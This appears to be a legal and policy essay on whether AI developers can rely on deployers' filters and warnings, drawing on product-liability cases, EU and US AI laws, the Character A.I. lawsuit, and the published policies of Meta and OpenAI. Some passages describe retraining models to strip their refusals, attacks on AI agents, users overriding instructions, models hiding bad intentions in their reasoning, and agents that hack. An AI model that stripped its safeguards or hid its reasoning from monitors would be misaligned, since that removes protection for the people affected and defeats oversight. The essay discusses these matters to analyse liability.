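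DiFiore seems to have the better argument about the general rule, since some intermediaries know their customers well and others don't, and there is little reason to treat them all alike. But Rivera seems to have the better argument about the facts, because the exception depends on an informed decision and there was little sign that Taylor had made one.

### Relying on the buyer to pass on a warning

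Manufacturers sometimes rely on the buyer to warn other people about a danger. In January 1981, Cathy Persons rented skis from a shop called Cornice and wore them with her own boots, whose thermoplastic gripped the shop's Salomon bindings too tightly without lubrication. Nobody had warned her about this. When she fell, the bindings didn't release, and she injured her knee. A jury found for Salomon, and a California appeals court upheld the verdict in *Persons v. Salomon North America, Inc.* (1990), in an opinion by Justice Scotland.

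There was evidence that Salomon had told the shop about the problem through technical manuals and certification courses, and had taught it to recognise and treat the boots. Persons argued that Salomon should also have put a warning on the bindings. But her own expert said he would have trouble telling which boots in a shop were thermoplastic, and would use a special measuring device to be sure. A label could not have held the instructions, and few skiers could have followed them.

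The shop's technicians, by contrast, saw every customer's boots and set every binding. They could lubricate the boots or refuse to rent the skis. The shop also had its own legal duty to warn customers and would be liable if it didn't. Scotland concluded that Salomon could reasonably rely on the shop.

In 2016, the California Supreme Court rejected a similar defence from Special Electric, a supplier of asbestos. From 1969 to 1979, William Webb handled cement pipe as a warehouseman and truck driver. The pipe shed dust and carried no warning. Its manufacturer, Johns-Manville, was the country's oldest and largest maker of asbestos products. Some of the pipe contained traces of crocidolite, the most toxic form of asbestos, which Special Electric supplied. In 2011, Webb learned he had mesothelioma, a fatal cancer caused by asbestos.

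The jury assigned 49% of the fault to Johns-Manville, 18% to Special Electric and 33% to others. The trial judge then overturned the verdict against Special Electric, which had argued that it had no duty to warn a buyer as expert as Johns-Manville. California's highest court restored the verdict. The American Law Institute, which publishes influential summaries of American law, describes the verdict as worth several million dollars.

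Under the court's test, a supplier must prove that it either warned the buyer adequately or sold to a buyer that it knew was aware, or should have been aware, of the specific danger. It must also prove that it actually and reasonably relied on the buyer to warn others. A supplier that never considered what the buyer would do therefore can't claim afterwards that it was relying on the buyer.

Whether reliance was reasonable depends mainly on three things:

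- **The gravity of the risk.** This covers both how serious the harm could be and how likely it is. A supplier of something extremely dangerous may have to take extra steps, such as asking how the buyer warns people.
- **The buyer's reliability.** Courts consider the buyer's knowledge, reputation, willingness and ability to warn, and whether a warning would hurt its sales. They judge the supplier by what a reasonable company would have known about the buyer, so failing to ask is not a safe strategy.
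- **The feasibility of acting directly.** A company that sells packaged goods can print a warning on the box. A company that fills a buyer's tank truck may have no way to reach the people who eventually use the product.

These considerations resemble those in the Hand formula. The buyer's own legal duty to warn counts in the supplier's favour, because people may generally presume that others will obey the law. But the court added that a supplier can't ignore facts it knows that suggest a substantial risk that the buyer will fail to warn.

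Special Electric's case was weak on almost every point. Johns-Manville knew a great deal about asbestos, but nothing proved that it knew how much more dangerous crocidolite was than other types. At least one Special Electric salesman had told customers that crocidolite was safer. No evidence showed that Special Electric had relied on Johns-Manville to warn anyone, and a former Johns-Manville employee testified that the company had not warned even its own workers before the mid-1970s.

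Two of the seven justices agreed with the result but thought the test too lenient. Chief Justice Cantil-Sakauye objected that a supplier could skip its own warning merely because the buyer should have known of the danger. Warning a direct customer costs almost nothing, she wrote, and if every company is allowed to assume that the next one knows, a product could pass through the whole supply chain without a warning. She also thought information technology might now let suppliers of raw materials trace and warn the people at risk.

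The contrast between Salomon and Special Electric should be read with some care, because separate juries decided the two cases and the appeals courts were deciding whether to leave those verdicts in place, which they did. Another jury might have found against Salomon, especially since the evidence that it had warned the shop was open to dispute.

### What decided the cases

The cases about safety devices depended mainly on whether the manufacturer could feasibly fit a device that suited every normal use. Havir could have fitted one, so it was not allowed to leave the job to buyers. Ford had no device that suited every use, because many of its chassis didn't need a buzzer. Bobcat argued that renters didn't need a door to move soil, and that making the door standard would have forced it on customers who were better off without it. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly distinguished refusals that barely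 inconvenience legitimate users from refusals that would ruin the product for them.

How likely the buyer was to act mattered less in these cases than in the cases about warnings, where the buyer's reliability is part of the test. Buyers' poor record counted against Havir, but Ford won without showing that Leach was reliable. The difference makes sense because a manufacturer that can build in a device doesn't need to predict what anyone else will do. But a warning that depends on the user's boots is useful only if somebody looks at the boots, so the manufacturer has to consider whether that person will.

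In either kind of case, a court can reject a company's claim that it relied on the buyer if the company knew the buyer would not act. Such knowledge counted against the company that rebuilt a press for an owner unlikely to install a guard, and it would have counted against any supplier that knew how Johns-Manville treated its own workers. Similarly, a contract requiring deployers to install filters is helpful evidence for an AI developer, but it may carry little weight if the developer has data showing that deployers don't install them.

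The rulings also give little support to the idea that one party must bear the whole loss. In the asbestos case and the loader trial, juries assigned the buyer about half of the fault and still found the supplier partly responsible. Two trials are too few to show a pattern, and the loader verdict against Bobcat was overturned, but a developer should not assume that a deployer's carelessness will clear it of liability.

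### Applying the tests to a hosted model

None of these cases involved software, so applying them to AI models is an analogy that a court might not accept. The table shows roughly what each test would imply if a court accepted the analogy.

| Test | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Could the maker feasibly fit a device that suits every normal use? | Often yes, both in the model and on the servers | Yes before release, but users can remove some safeguards |
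| Who has the custom, the expertise and the practical opportunity? | Deployers for checks specific to a task, developers for flaws in the model | The same before release, but only whoever runs the model can act afterwards |
| Is it a sound component that someone else built into a product? | Doubtful if the developer helps with the product or the error began in the model | More plausible if another firm retrains the model and builds its own product |
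| Did an informed buyer decline an optional device? | The developer can record what each customer was offered and chose | The developer may not know who the users are |
| Did the supplier actually and reasonably rely on the buyer to warn others? | Possible to prove, and the developer may also be able to act directly | Hard to prove for strangers whose reliability nobody has assessed |

A refusal to help build biological weapons suits all of an AI developer's customers, so under the reasoning against Havir the developer could not leave that safeguard to a firm that sells a tool for summarising clinical notes. A rule against naming drug doses is more like Ford's buzzer, because the rule might suit some products but not the notes tool.

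Ford's argument is weaker for a hosted model because the developer doesn't have to sell everyone the same product. It can ask customers what they are building and apply different filters to different accounts. Ford had no feasible way of learning what each chassis would be used for. If the developer sells through a cloud host and can't see who its deployers are, its position is closer to Ford's.

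The comparison with a component is also imperfect. International's tank did nothing until professionals connected it to the rest of the plant, and Maxwell House had specified how to make it. A general-purpose model can answer questions as soon as someone sends them, and the developer chose its design. This makes the developer look more like Havir than International. But Ford won even though drivers could drive its chassis to Leach's factory, so a product that does something on its own can still count as unfinished.

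Suppose the developer offers an optional filter that checks drug doses, and the notes firm declines it because the filter keeps flagging legitimate treatments. If the firm understands clinical summaries and has its own dose checker, the developer could make a good case under the New York exception. That case would be harder to make if the filter was one of many items on a settings page that nobody at the firm had read. The firm's position also resembles the one in Taylor, since its decision affects other people's safety. DiFiore's reasoning suits a firm that sells only to hospitals whose staff it has trained, while Rivera's suits an app that lets anyone upload a medical note. Neither quite fits the patient, who doesn't choose or operate the tool.

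The warning test could apply if the developer told the firm that the model sometimes omits allergies and relied on the firm to tell doctors. The developer would have to prove that it gave an adequate warning and actually relied on the firm to pass it on. A written list of assumptions, like those car-parts suppliers provide, would be useful evidence of this. Because the harm could be fatal, the developer might also need to ask how the firm warns doctors. Unlike Special Electric, the developer may be able to warn doctors directly, because a model can include a warning in the summary, although the firm's software might remove it.

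A developer that monitors its model can learn which deployers ignore warnings or leave flags unread, and it can then hardly claim that it was reasonable to keep relying on them. A developer that deliberately avoids learning this gets only limited protection, because the California court judges a supplier by what a reasonable company would have known.

### Applying the tests to an open-weight model

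The component-parts rule fits fairly well when a legitimate firm downloads a model, retrains it and sells a product. The firm does to the model what Leach did to Ford's chassis, and the developer may never hear of it. The rule would still not protect a developer whose model was defective when the firm downloaded it. The version for bulk materials would also not apply if a court considered the model inherently dangerous, and the companies that release weights would probably dispute how to decide that.

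A model's refusals are more likely to be removed than the buttons that Havir should have fitted. A factory would gain little by removing the buttons, but somebody who wants a model's help with a crime has a strong reason to retrain it to stop refusing. Strict liability generally covers products that reach the user without substantial change, so a developer could argue that the retrained model is no longer its product. The injured person would reply that the developer could foresee the retraining. The developer's best answer might be a safeguard that is harder to undo, such as leaving dangerous material out of the training data.

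Anonymous downloads make both of the tests that depend on the buyer's knowledge harder to meet. Publishing a filter next to the weights and explaining why people should use it doesn't prove that a given user knew about the filter and was able to weigh the risks of running without it. The developer also doesn't learn whether that user can be trusted to warn others, which it would have to prove in California.

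The difficulty of reaching users would count in the developer's favour, as it does for companies that ship raw materials in bulk. But those companies usually have no other practical way to supply their product, whereas an AI developer can often choose between hosting a model and releasing its weights. Its inability to control the model later is therefore partly its own choice. Rivera made a related argument in dissent, writing that Bobcat had chosen to enter the rental market and should remain responsible for what it sold there. None of these rulings settles whether a supplier may rely on its lack of control when it chose to give that control up.

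The analogy is weakest when a malicious person runs the model himself. All of these tests depend on the buyer having some interest in safety, even if carelessness, cost or noise gets in the way. The bus company wanted its drivers to be safe and disagreed only about how to protect them. Someone who leaves out a filter to write malware has also made an informed choice, but that choice is no reason to trust him with other people's safety. Warnings don't help either, because the person at risk never uses the model and can't avoid a danger that someone else directs at him.

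## AI statutes, codes and lawsuits on what a developer may assume

Legislators in Europe and the United States have begun to write rules that apply directly to AI developers, and an American court has applied the component-parts rule to a chatbot. Few of these texts state explicitly whether a developer may rely on deployers' safeguards, so readers usually have to infer the answer from what the texts require the developer to do, prove or pay for.

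### The EU's AI Act and Code of Practice

The EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. In the Act's terms, the developer is the "provider" of a model, the firm that builds the clinical-notes tool is the "provider" of an AI system, and the hospital that uses the tool is the "deployer".

Williams and colleagues explain that the Act requires developers to make information and documentation about their models available to companies that intend to build the models into their own systems. The documents must explain a model's abilities and limits well enough for these companies to meet their own legal duties. A developer that complies can argue more convincingly that such a company knew about a weakness. But this duty doesn't require the company to tell the developer what it did about the weakness, which the developer would need to know before relying on the company's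 safeguards.

Developers of the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, must also test them and reduce the risks that arise from their use, however good their documentation is. Developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence don't have to supply the documentation, unless the model poses systemic risk.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closest to a direct answer. Developers can voluntarily follow the Code, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Under its safety chapter, a developer assessing systemic risk should consider, as far as it can reasonably foresee, the software into which others may integrate its model, partly because that software can affect how well safeguards work. The Code's examples of safeguards include input and output filters, and tools that other companies can use to reduce the risk.

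A developer that follows the Code may therefore count deployers' safeguards if it can reasonably foresee them. By the same reasoning, it must count foreseeable uses that make the model more dangerous, such as a product that lets the model run code on a customer's computers. A contract that requires filters helps only if it makes deployers more likely to use them. The Code also calls for safeguards that can withstand attacks such as retraining, given how the developer releases the model. The developer of an open-weight model should get very little credit for a filter that anyone can leave out.

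### When a deployer takes over the developer's duties

Under the EU AI Act, a company that changes somebody else's AI system can become its provider, for example by turning a system that was not high-risk into a high-risk one. The original provider then no longer has a provider's responsibilities for that system, though it must cooperate and hand over information. It doesn't have to hand over documentation if it had clearly ruled out such a change. A written prohibition can therefore reduce the original provider's duties even if it doesn't prevent the change.

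Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that retrains a general-purpose model normally becomes the provider of a new model if the retraining uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Before the guidelines appeared, Williams and colleagues noted that the EU's AI Office expected very few companies that retrain models to be covered. The notes firm's retraining on clinical text would almost certainly fall far below the threshold.

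The threshold of a third of the original computing power makes sense as a way to spare small firms, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous a modification is. Williams and colleagues cite several experiments in which researchers removed a model's safety training, in one case cheaply. A company could do the same and stay far below the threshold, so the developer can't assume that the law has made somebody else responsible for the result.

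Williams and colleagues considered three ways to deal with companies that modify models, with the EU and the UK in mind. The table lists their objections to each.

| Option | What it could involve | Objections |
|---|---|---|
| Regulate the companies that modify models | Testing modified models for new dangerous abilities, reporting incidents | These companies are numerous and varied, may lack the information to find the risks, and could find the rules a heavy burden |
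| Make developers guard against modifications | Keeping certain safeguards in place, limiting what others may change | Developers can't predict every modification and may become too restrictive, and regulators may be unable to step in when the developers' measures fail |
| Add no new regulation | Voluntary guidance, clearer rules on who must pay for harm | This may not reduce the risks enough |

They recommend voluntary guidance for everyone. They also recommend that any government regulation of developers include some duties to guard against modifications. They would add duties for companies that modify models only where those companies can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

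Under this plan, the developer has to prepare for deployers who make its model less safe, which is almost the opposite of relying on them. That seems right for dangerous abilities, since a single company that removes the safeguards can do great harm. It is less convincing for ordinary errors, because the developer knows less than the notes firm about what makes a summary safe. The proposals also leave out firms that use a model unchanged, even if they ignore every warning about it.

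The AI Act mostly concerns what companies owe regulators and one another. A patient seeking compensation for an injury would turn to product liability law. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which expressly covers software, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers of the most powerful models to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and it forbids materially false or misleading statements about those risks. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that amendments would bring it closer to California's law. The act was due to take effect in January 2027.

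California's law doesn't set a minimum level of protection, so a developer may rely on deployers' safeguards. But the developer must describe its approach honestly in a public framework. If the framework stated that hospitals and other business customers monitor all risky uses of its model, and the developer had evidence that many of them did no monitoring, the statement could break the law even if nobody had been harmed.

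The law also excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. This protects a developer whose model was incidental to a disaster, but it gives much less protection to one whose model supplied dangerous knowledge that the deployer failed to filter.

### Google and the Character A.I. lawsuit

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, concerned Sewell Setzer III, who was 14 when he began using Character A.I. in April 2023. The app lets people talk to chatbots that imitate fictional characters, celebrities and others. Setzer became deeply attached to one of the chatbots and died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that made the app, its two founders and Google.

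The founders had worked at Google on a language model called LaMDA. In 2021, according to Garcia, Google refused to release it to the public, citing its safety and fairness policies, and the founders left that November. She alleged that the model behind their app began at Google, and that Google later supplied specialised computing that the app could not have existed without. Google replied that it had neither made nor distributed the app.

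In May 2025 the court allowed nearly all of Garcia's claims to proceed, including those against Google. It had to treat her allegations as true at this stage, so it decided only that they would support those claims if she could prove them.

Florida's component-parts rule has the same two exceptions as California's, one for defective components and one for suppliers that help build their components into a defective product. The court thought that Google would not have supplied a component if Character had merely used similar technology that Google had made public. But Garcia alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design, besides providing the computing. The alleged defect was the model's human-like manner, which led Sewell to read too much into what it wrote.

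This gives developers that publish research some reassurance. Developers that release weights have more reason for caution, because an app built on downloaded weights contains the developer's actual model, not just similar technology. A developer that hosts a model and helps a customer build its product resembles Google as Garcia described it. Still, the court distinguished an earlier case in which a company designed car seats with the carmaker, and that collaboration alone did not make the company a substantial participant in fitting the seats to the car.

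According to the order, a company in Florida that creates a foreseeable risk and can control it has a duty "either to lessen the risk or see that sufficient precautions are taken". A developer could, in principle, satisfy this through a deployer's precautions. But it would have to do more than expect the deployer to take them, and a developer that doesn't know whether its deployers have working filters would struggle to show that it had done more.

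Garcia said that precautions were missing, several of them deployment safeguards, including age checks, a way to report problems and a way to exclude indecent content. Google could argue that Character was responsible for these, but that would not answer the complaint about the model's manner, which was present before anyone built an app around the model.

Garcia also accused Google of aiding Character's wrongdoing. For this claim, she must show that Google actually knew of the wrongdoing, not just that it should have known, and that its help went beyond routine business services. The court found that Google's internal research on LaMDA's dangers could support an inference that Google knew. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's technology law blog, pointed out that the court could not yet consider what either company had done about those dangers after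 2021. The inference might fail if Google thought that it or Character had dealt with them.

A developer's sincere belief that a deployer's safeguards would work might defeat a claim that depends on the developer's knowledge, even if the belief was careless. To defeat a negligence claim, the belief would have to be reasonable.

Google strongly disagreed with the ruling, and its spokesperson denied in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* that the company had created, designed or managed the app or any component of it. Garcia's lawyer called it historic that Google could be liable as a component maker for supplying the infrastructure behind the app. If other courts accept that view, both cloud hosts and developers would have reason to worry.

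### The AI LEAD Act

Two bills in Congress would settle some of these questions. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the *AI LEAD Act* in September 2025. It gained two more sponsors in March 2026 but has not moved past introduction, according to PolicyRisk, a site that tracks legislation.

The bill would make developers liable for carelessness in design and warnings, and strictly liable for a product that was unreasonably dangerous when they supplied it, including when someone misused it in a foreseeable way. A developer would not be strictly liable for harm caused solely by a "substantial modification", meaning a deliberate change by the deployer that the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated, and that altered the product's purpose, use or design.

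A deployer that leaves out a filter hasn't obviously changed the product, so the developer could not easily use this exception. The word "solely" narrows the exception further, because a weakness in the original model might also have contributed to the harm.

Developers can still rely on deployers' safeguards to some extent. Someone suing over a defective design would normally have to prove that the developer could have adopted a reasonable alternative. The developer could reply that the alternative was unreasonable because it would have ruined the model for legitimate users, and that the hospitals deploying the model were better placed to catch the same errors.

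Deployers would get stronger protection. They would be liable if they substantially modified the product or intentionally misused it, or if the developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach. Otherwise, a deployer could ask the court to drop it from the case, as long as the developer was in the case and able to pay. This is roughly the reverse of putting the whole burden on the deployer, the rule that backfired in Laufer and colleagues' model.

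However, the notes firm might not get this protection. The bill defines a developer as anyone who designs, codes or produces an AI system, and an application can be an AI system. The firm designed its tool, so it would probably count as the tool's developer, with the hospital as the deployer. It would then owe the same care in designing its tool as the company that trained the model owed in designing the model.

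### The Future of Life Institute's model bills

The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* is stricter. It treats the developer of a frontier model (one of the most powerful general-purpose models) as the manufacturer of a product. The institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, wrote the act as a template for state legislatures, so it has no legal force until a state adopts it.

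A developer could avoid that status by showing that somebody else had substantially altered the model in a way the developer could not reasonably have foreseen, and that the alteration caused the harm. Routine retraining doesn't count, nor does any change the developer should have known its release would make possible. The developer has to prove all of this, whereas the Senate bill doesn't specify who must prove its exception.

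The table shows how each bill would probably treat some things that deployers do.

| What happens | AI LEAD Act | Frontier AI Product Liability Act |
|---|---|---|
| The notes firm retrains the model on clinical notes | The developer stays liable for defects if it anticipated this | The developer stays liable, because this is routine |
| A stranger retrains an open-weight model to remove its refusals | The developer probably stays liable, because such changes are well known | The developer stays liable if it should have known that release would allow this |
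| The firm turns its summariser into a tool that prescribes drugs | The developer may escape strict liability if it didn't anticipate the change and the change alone caused the harm | The developer may escape if it can prove that the change was unforeseeable and caused the harm |
| The firm leaves out a recommended filter | The omission alone probably doesn't excuse the developer | The omission doesn't excuse the developer, but the firm may share the liability |

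Under the institute's bill, a court deciding whether a model was defective would still have to consider whether the developer and others in the supply chain, including deployers, maintained reasonable protections such as access controls, monitoring and filters. A human check counts for little if it isn't practical under realistic conditions. For example, review by a clinician who has ten seconds to compare a summary with a long note would be a weak defence for either the developer or the deployer.

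The court would also consider whether the developer had tested the model in any high-risk field where the developer could foresee its use. A developer that knows hospitals use its model would therefore take a risk if it cut medical testing because the notes firm had promised weekly checks.

The bills also differ on who bears the loss when a deployer can't pay. Suppose a patient suffers $10m of harm, a court finds the developer 40% responsible and the notes firm 60%, and the firm has only $1m. The Senate bill seems to limit each company to its own portion. The developer would pay $4m and the firm $1m, and the patient would go without the other $5m. The institute's bill makes the companies jointly and severally liable, so the patient could probably collect $9m from the developer, which would have little hope of recovering the extra $5m from the firm. A developer in that position has a strong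 financial reason to ask whether its deployers are careful and insured.

A companion proposal, which the Future of Life Institute (2026) summarised in July, covers catastrophes, including events that kill at least 100 people, seriously injure at least 500 or cause at least $1bn of property damage. Only the developers of frontier models would be liable, not deployers or users. A developer would benefit from a deployer's filter only if the filter prevented a catastrophe. Even a reasonable belief that deployers would install one would be no defence.

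The proposal therefore gives developers a strong reason to predict deployers' behaviour accurately. But deployers may be careless if somebody else always pays, which is the objection Visscher raised about manufacturers. The institute would presumably answer that developers control the model and are better placed to prevent such harm. Its product liability bill includes a finding that deployers have limited ability to test models or guard against their flaws. That finding is more persuasive when the deployer is a two-person start-up than when it is a large cloud company.

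### The Senate bill on hacking by AI agents

AI agents are systems that carry out tasks by themselves, for example by running code and logging into other services. In September 2026, Hawley proposed making companies liable for designing agents recklessly and users liable for deploying them recklessly, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. On 1 October, he and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act.

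According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would make a developer civilly and criminally liable if it knew or had reason to know that an agent was capable of hacking and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. An operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes damage by hacking. "Reason to know" sounds closer to negligence than to the recklessness Hawley had first described, so developers appear to face a stricter standard than operators.

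A developer's ability to defend itself by pointing to an operator's monitoring would depend on how courts read "reasonable safeguards". The developer's liability depends on its own failure, which suggests that a promise from the operator would not be enough. But limits on an agent's access to passwords and computers may be the most effective safeguard, and the operator often controls them. A developer that supplied these limits, switched them on by default and warned operators not to remove them would have a much better case than one that only asked operators to be careful.

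The bill had not passed by 9 November 2026, when the American law firm Dickinson Wright published *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent*, and President Trump has repeatedly rejected further regulation of AI. The firm also describes two lawsuits against OpenAI. A non-profit group sued under California's computer-access law, and Florida's attorney general has asked for an order to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safety measures that a third party has approved. Both cases largely concern systems that OpenAI ran or offered to the public itself, so they are unlikely to show how far a developer may rely on another company.

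Keith (2026), in *Panel*, reported that experts at a Congressional Internet Caucus event in October thought liability for AI agents would be harder to establish when several parties had modified an open-source model. Some also warned against assuming that a developer had criminal intent merely because its agent broke the law.

### Contracts that assign responsibility to the deployer

One large AI provider's updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes, according to Dickinson Wright. Such a term should matter less in a lawsuit by an injured patient, who never agreed to it, than in a dispute between the provider and its customer.

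The pending proposals would restrict these terms. The AI LEAD Act would prevent developers from using contracts with deployers to waive rights or unreasonably limit their own liability. The institute's bill would void any promise by a deployer to cover a developer's liability under it. These restrictions target contracts that shift the cost of an accident to the deployer without making one less likely. A contract that requires a deployer to test its filters and report the results could still help a developer, since it would make relying on those filters more reasonable.

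### Negligence or strict liability

These bills reflect a disagreement over whether a careful developer should have to pay at all. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) gives a qualified defence of negligence as the main basis for liability. A developer that reasonably relied on its deployers may owe nothing under negligence but may still have to pay under strict liability.

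Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, thinks negligence is flexible enough for models that can do many things and keep changing. It can also better account for benefits that the developer doesn't receive. Suppose releasing a model earns its developer $3m, gives other people $10m of benefits that they don't pay for, and causes $5m of harm that no reasonable precaution would prevent. Society gains $8m. A developer that had to pay for all the harm would lose $2m, so it wouldn't release the model, but under negligence it would.

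The argument depends on the size of those outside benefits. If they were worth only $1m, society would lose $1m from the release, but the developer would still profit unless a court found the release itself careless. Other scholars favour strict liability, at least for some harms. Ramakrishnan cites Renee Henson, who defends it for catastrophes caused by AI, and Gabriel Weil, whose proposal adds punitive damages. Their case seems strongest for catastrophes, where reliance on deployers is hardest to justify.

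Negligence is also hard to prove because the injured person has to show what the developer did wrong, and the company holds most of the evidence. Ramakrishnan proposes that courts borrow a "malfunction doctrine" from product liability. If a model behaved much as a human criminal or deliberate wrongdoer would, or clearly fell short of legitimate expectations of safety, the injured person could take the case to a jury without further proof of carelessness. A patient harmed by an invented drug dose might then not need to identify which test the developer skipped. The developer could presumably still tell the jury that it had good reason to expect the notes firm to check doses.

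Ramakrishnan also warns that the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks, and doubts that changing the liability rules could fully solve this. For example, a developer that surveys its deployers to see whether it can rely on their safeguards, and finds that half have no working filters, has created evidence against itself. The institute's bill tries to counter this by requiring developers to keep safety records for six years. A court may assume that missing records were unfavorable to the developer, and may treat poor testing as a sign that the model was defective.

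Such penalties come after someone has been hurt, and a developer may gamble that nobody will be. Ramakrishnan therefore wants government bodies or neutral experts to have the power to check, before any harm occurs, that developers are investigating and reducing their models' risks. If a developer's safety case relied on deployers' safeguards, the same bodies or experts could ask for evidence that those safeguards exist and work.

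## What developers' own policies expect of deployers

A regulator looking for evidence that a developer relies on its deployers could start with the documents the developer publishes. A model card describes the model's abilities, the developer's tests and the recommended uses. A deployer has to follow those recommendations only if its contract or the law requires it. A licence or terms of service set out what the deployer promises in return for access. Some developers also publish safety frameworks, which are their own rules for deciding whether a model is safe enough to release.

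### Meta's advice to add guardrails

Meta divides the safety work on its Llama models between itself and deployers. In *Llama-4-Scout-17B-16E*, a page with the model card and licence for a model released in April 2025, Meta warns against deploying Llama 4 in isolation and tells deployers to add guardrails "as required". It supplies free tools for this, including Llama Guard, which filters prompts and answers. Meta trained the model to handle a standard set of risks, partly to reduce deployers' safety work, and left deployers to tailor safety to their own products. It also worked to make Llama 4 refuse fewer harmless requests.

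Some of Meta's assumptions are as specific as those in a car-parts supplier's safety manual. The model supports 12 languages, and Meta tested its image understanding with up to five images at a time. A deployer that goes beyond either limit is responsible for making that use safe. But Meta's advice to add "guardrails as required" leaves the deployer to decide which guardrails are required. The firm that makes the clinical-notes tool could install Llama Guard and believe it had followed the advice, although a filter for harmful content probably won't detect a wrong dose. Llama Guard is itself a Llama model, so it may share some weaknesses with the model it checks.

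Meta's Llama licence requires deployers to obey the law and Meta's acceptable use policy, which bans some uses outright. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* gives the example of an electric company that wants to use Llama to manage a city's grid. The policy forbids this regardless of the company's safeguards. But no clause in the licence requires deployers to install a filter, so a firm that leaves one out ignores Meta's advice but does not clearly break its contract.

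If a deployer breaks the licence, Meta can end it, and the deployer must then delete the model. Meta would first have to find out about the breach, but it cannot see a downloaded model's inputs or outputs and has no access to the products that other companies build. In its *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, Meta asks people to report violations. It also asks anyone downloading the model from Hugging Face for their legal name, date of birth and organisation, so it may know much more about who has the model than about how they use it.

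### What changed in 2026

Meta seemed to be moving away from open weights in April 2026, when it launched Muse Spark, a model that people could not download (Fortune, 2026). In August it released the weights of a smaller model, Muse Glimmer, which runs on a home computer. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* reported that Muse Spark 1.2 would follow.

The advice to deployers has become a little more detailed. Meta's *Muse-Glimmer-30B-GGUF* "strongly" recommends guardrails and suggests that a person confirm any irreversible action by an AI agent. It also makes deployers responsible for assessing and reducing the risks if people under 18 may use their products.

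However, the licence requires less of deployers than before. Meta released Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that doesn't restrict harmful uses or require deployers to cover claims against Meta arising from their use of the model. Meta has therefore given up a legal ground for acting against a deployer that misuses the model without breaking the law. It may not have lost much in practice. Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* recommends that developers consider licences that prohibit harmful uses, but acknowledges that such licences are hard to enforce and may drive people towards models with fewer restrictions and less investment in safety.

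In one benchmark of attacks on AI agents, 28.4% of the attacks succeeded against Muse Glimmer, slightly more than against a similar model from Google and fewer than against one from Alibaba. A deployer whose agent reads emails from strangers would be unwise to treat Meta's advice as optional. People downloaded one version of the model about 137,000 times in a month, and Meta can't tell which of those downloads ended up in a product with guardrails.

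A cloud host could make Meta's advice a condition of using the model on its servers. Microsoft's model catalogue entry, *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct*, repeats the advice to add Meta's protections but doesn't oblige anyone to follow it. NVIDIA (2026) applies its own service terms and model agreement to people who try Muse Glimmer on its website, but those terms don't bind someone who downloads the same model from Hugging Face.

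### OpenAI's open-weight models

OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains that some deployers will need extra safeguards to match the protections OpenAI builds into its hosted models. OpenAI published a "model card" instead of its usual "system card" because other companies would build the systems around these models and make their own decisions about safety.

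Some of the card's warnings are specific enough to change what a sensible deployer does. The gpt-oss models were worse than o4-mini, one of OpenAI's hosted models, at following a deployer's instructions when a user tried to override them, so a deployer that protects its product mainly with such instructions will get less protection than it would with o4-mini. OpenAI also warns that the models are not intended for diagnosing or treating disease, which the notes firm would need to consider before adding treatment advice.

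Some OpenAI models write out their reasoning before they answer. OpenAI avoided training them to make that reasoning look acceptable, because they might have learned to hide bad intentions. Deployers can therefore monitor the reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. But the reasoning can also contain false or offensive text, so OpenAI tells deployers to filter or summarise it before showing it to users. If a deployer shows the raw reasoning and never monitors it, users may see that text and OpenAI's choice doesn't make the deployer's product safer.

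OpenAI's *Usage Policy* for gpt-oss-20b is two sentences long and asks users only to agree to comply with applicable law. OpenAI says in a help article that it does not serve the gpt-oss models through its API, so the monitoring it applies there can't show how people use them.

OpenAI also offers deployers a free filter. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* describes the filter, a model that reads a deployer's policy and a piece of content, then judges whether the content breaks the policy. OpenAI leaves deployers to decide how to use these judgements, "if at all". Offering a free filter probably increases the number of deployers that have one, but a developer can't measure coverage by counting downloads.

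### Identifying users of hosted models

OpenAI can demand more from deployers of its hosted models because it can refuse to serve them. Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI wants your ID before you access its future APIs*, reported that OpenAI planned to restrict future models to organisations verified with a government-issued ID. This check makes it harder for a banned customer to return under another name, but it does not show whether a deployer has its own safeguards, such as a dose checker in a hospital supplier's product.

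Even when a developer knows who the deployer is, it doesn't know who the deployer's users are. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends that deployers attach a "safety identifier" to each request so that OpenAI can trace abuse to one user. According to OpenAI's *How to incorporate a safety identifier*, the deployer should scramble the person's username or email address into a code, so that OpenAI can recognise a repeat offender without learning who it is.

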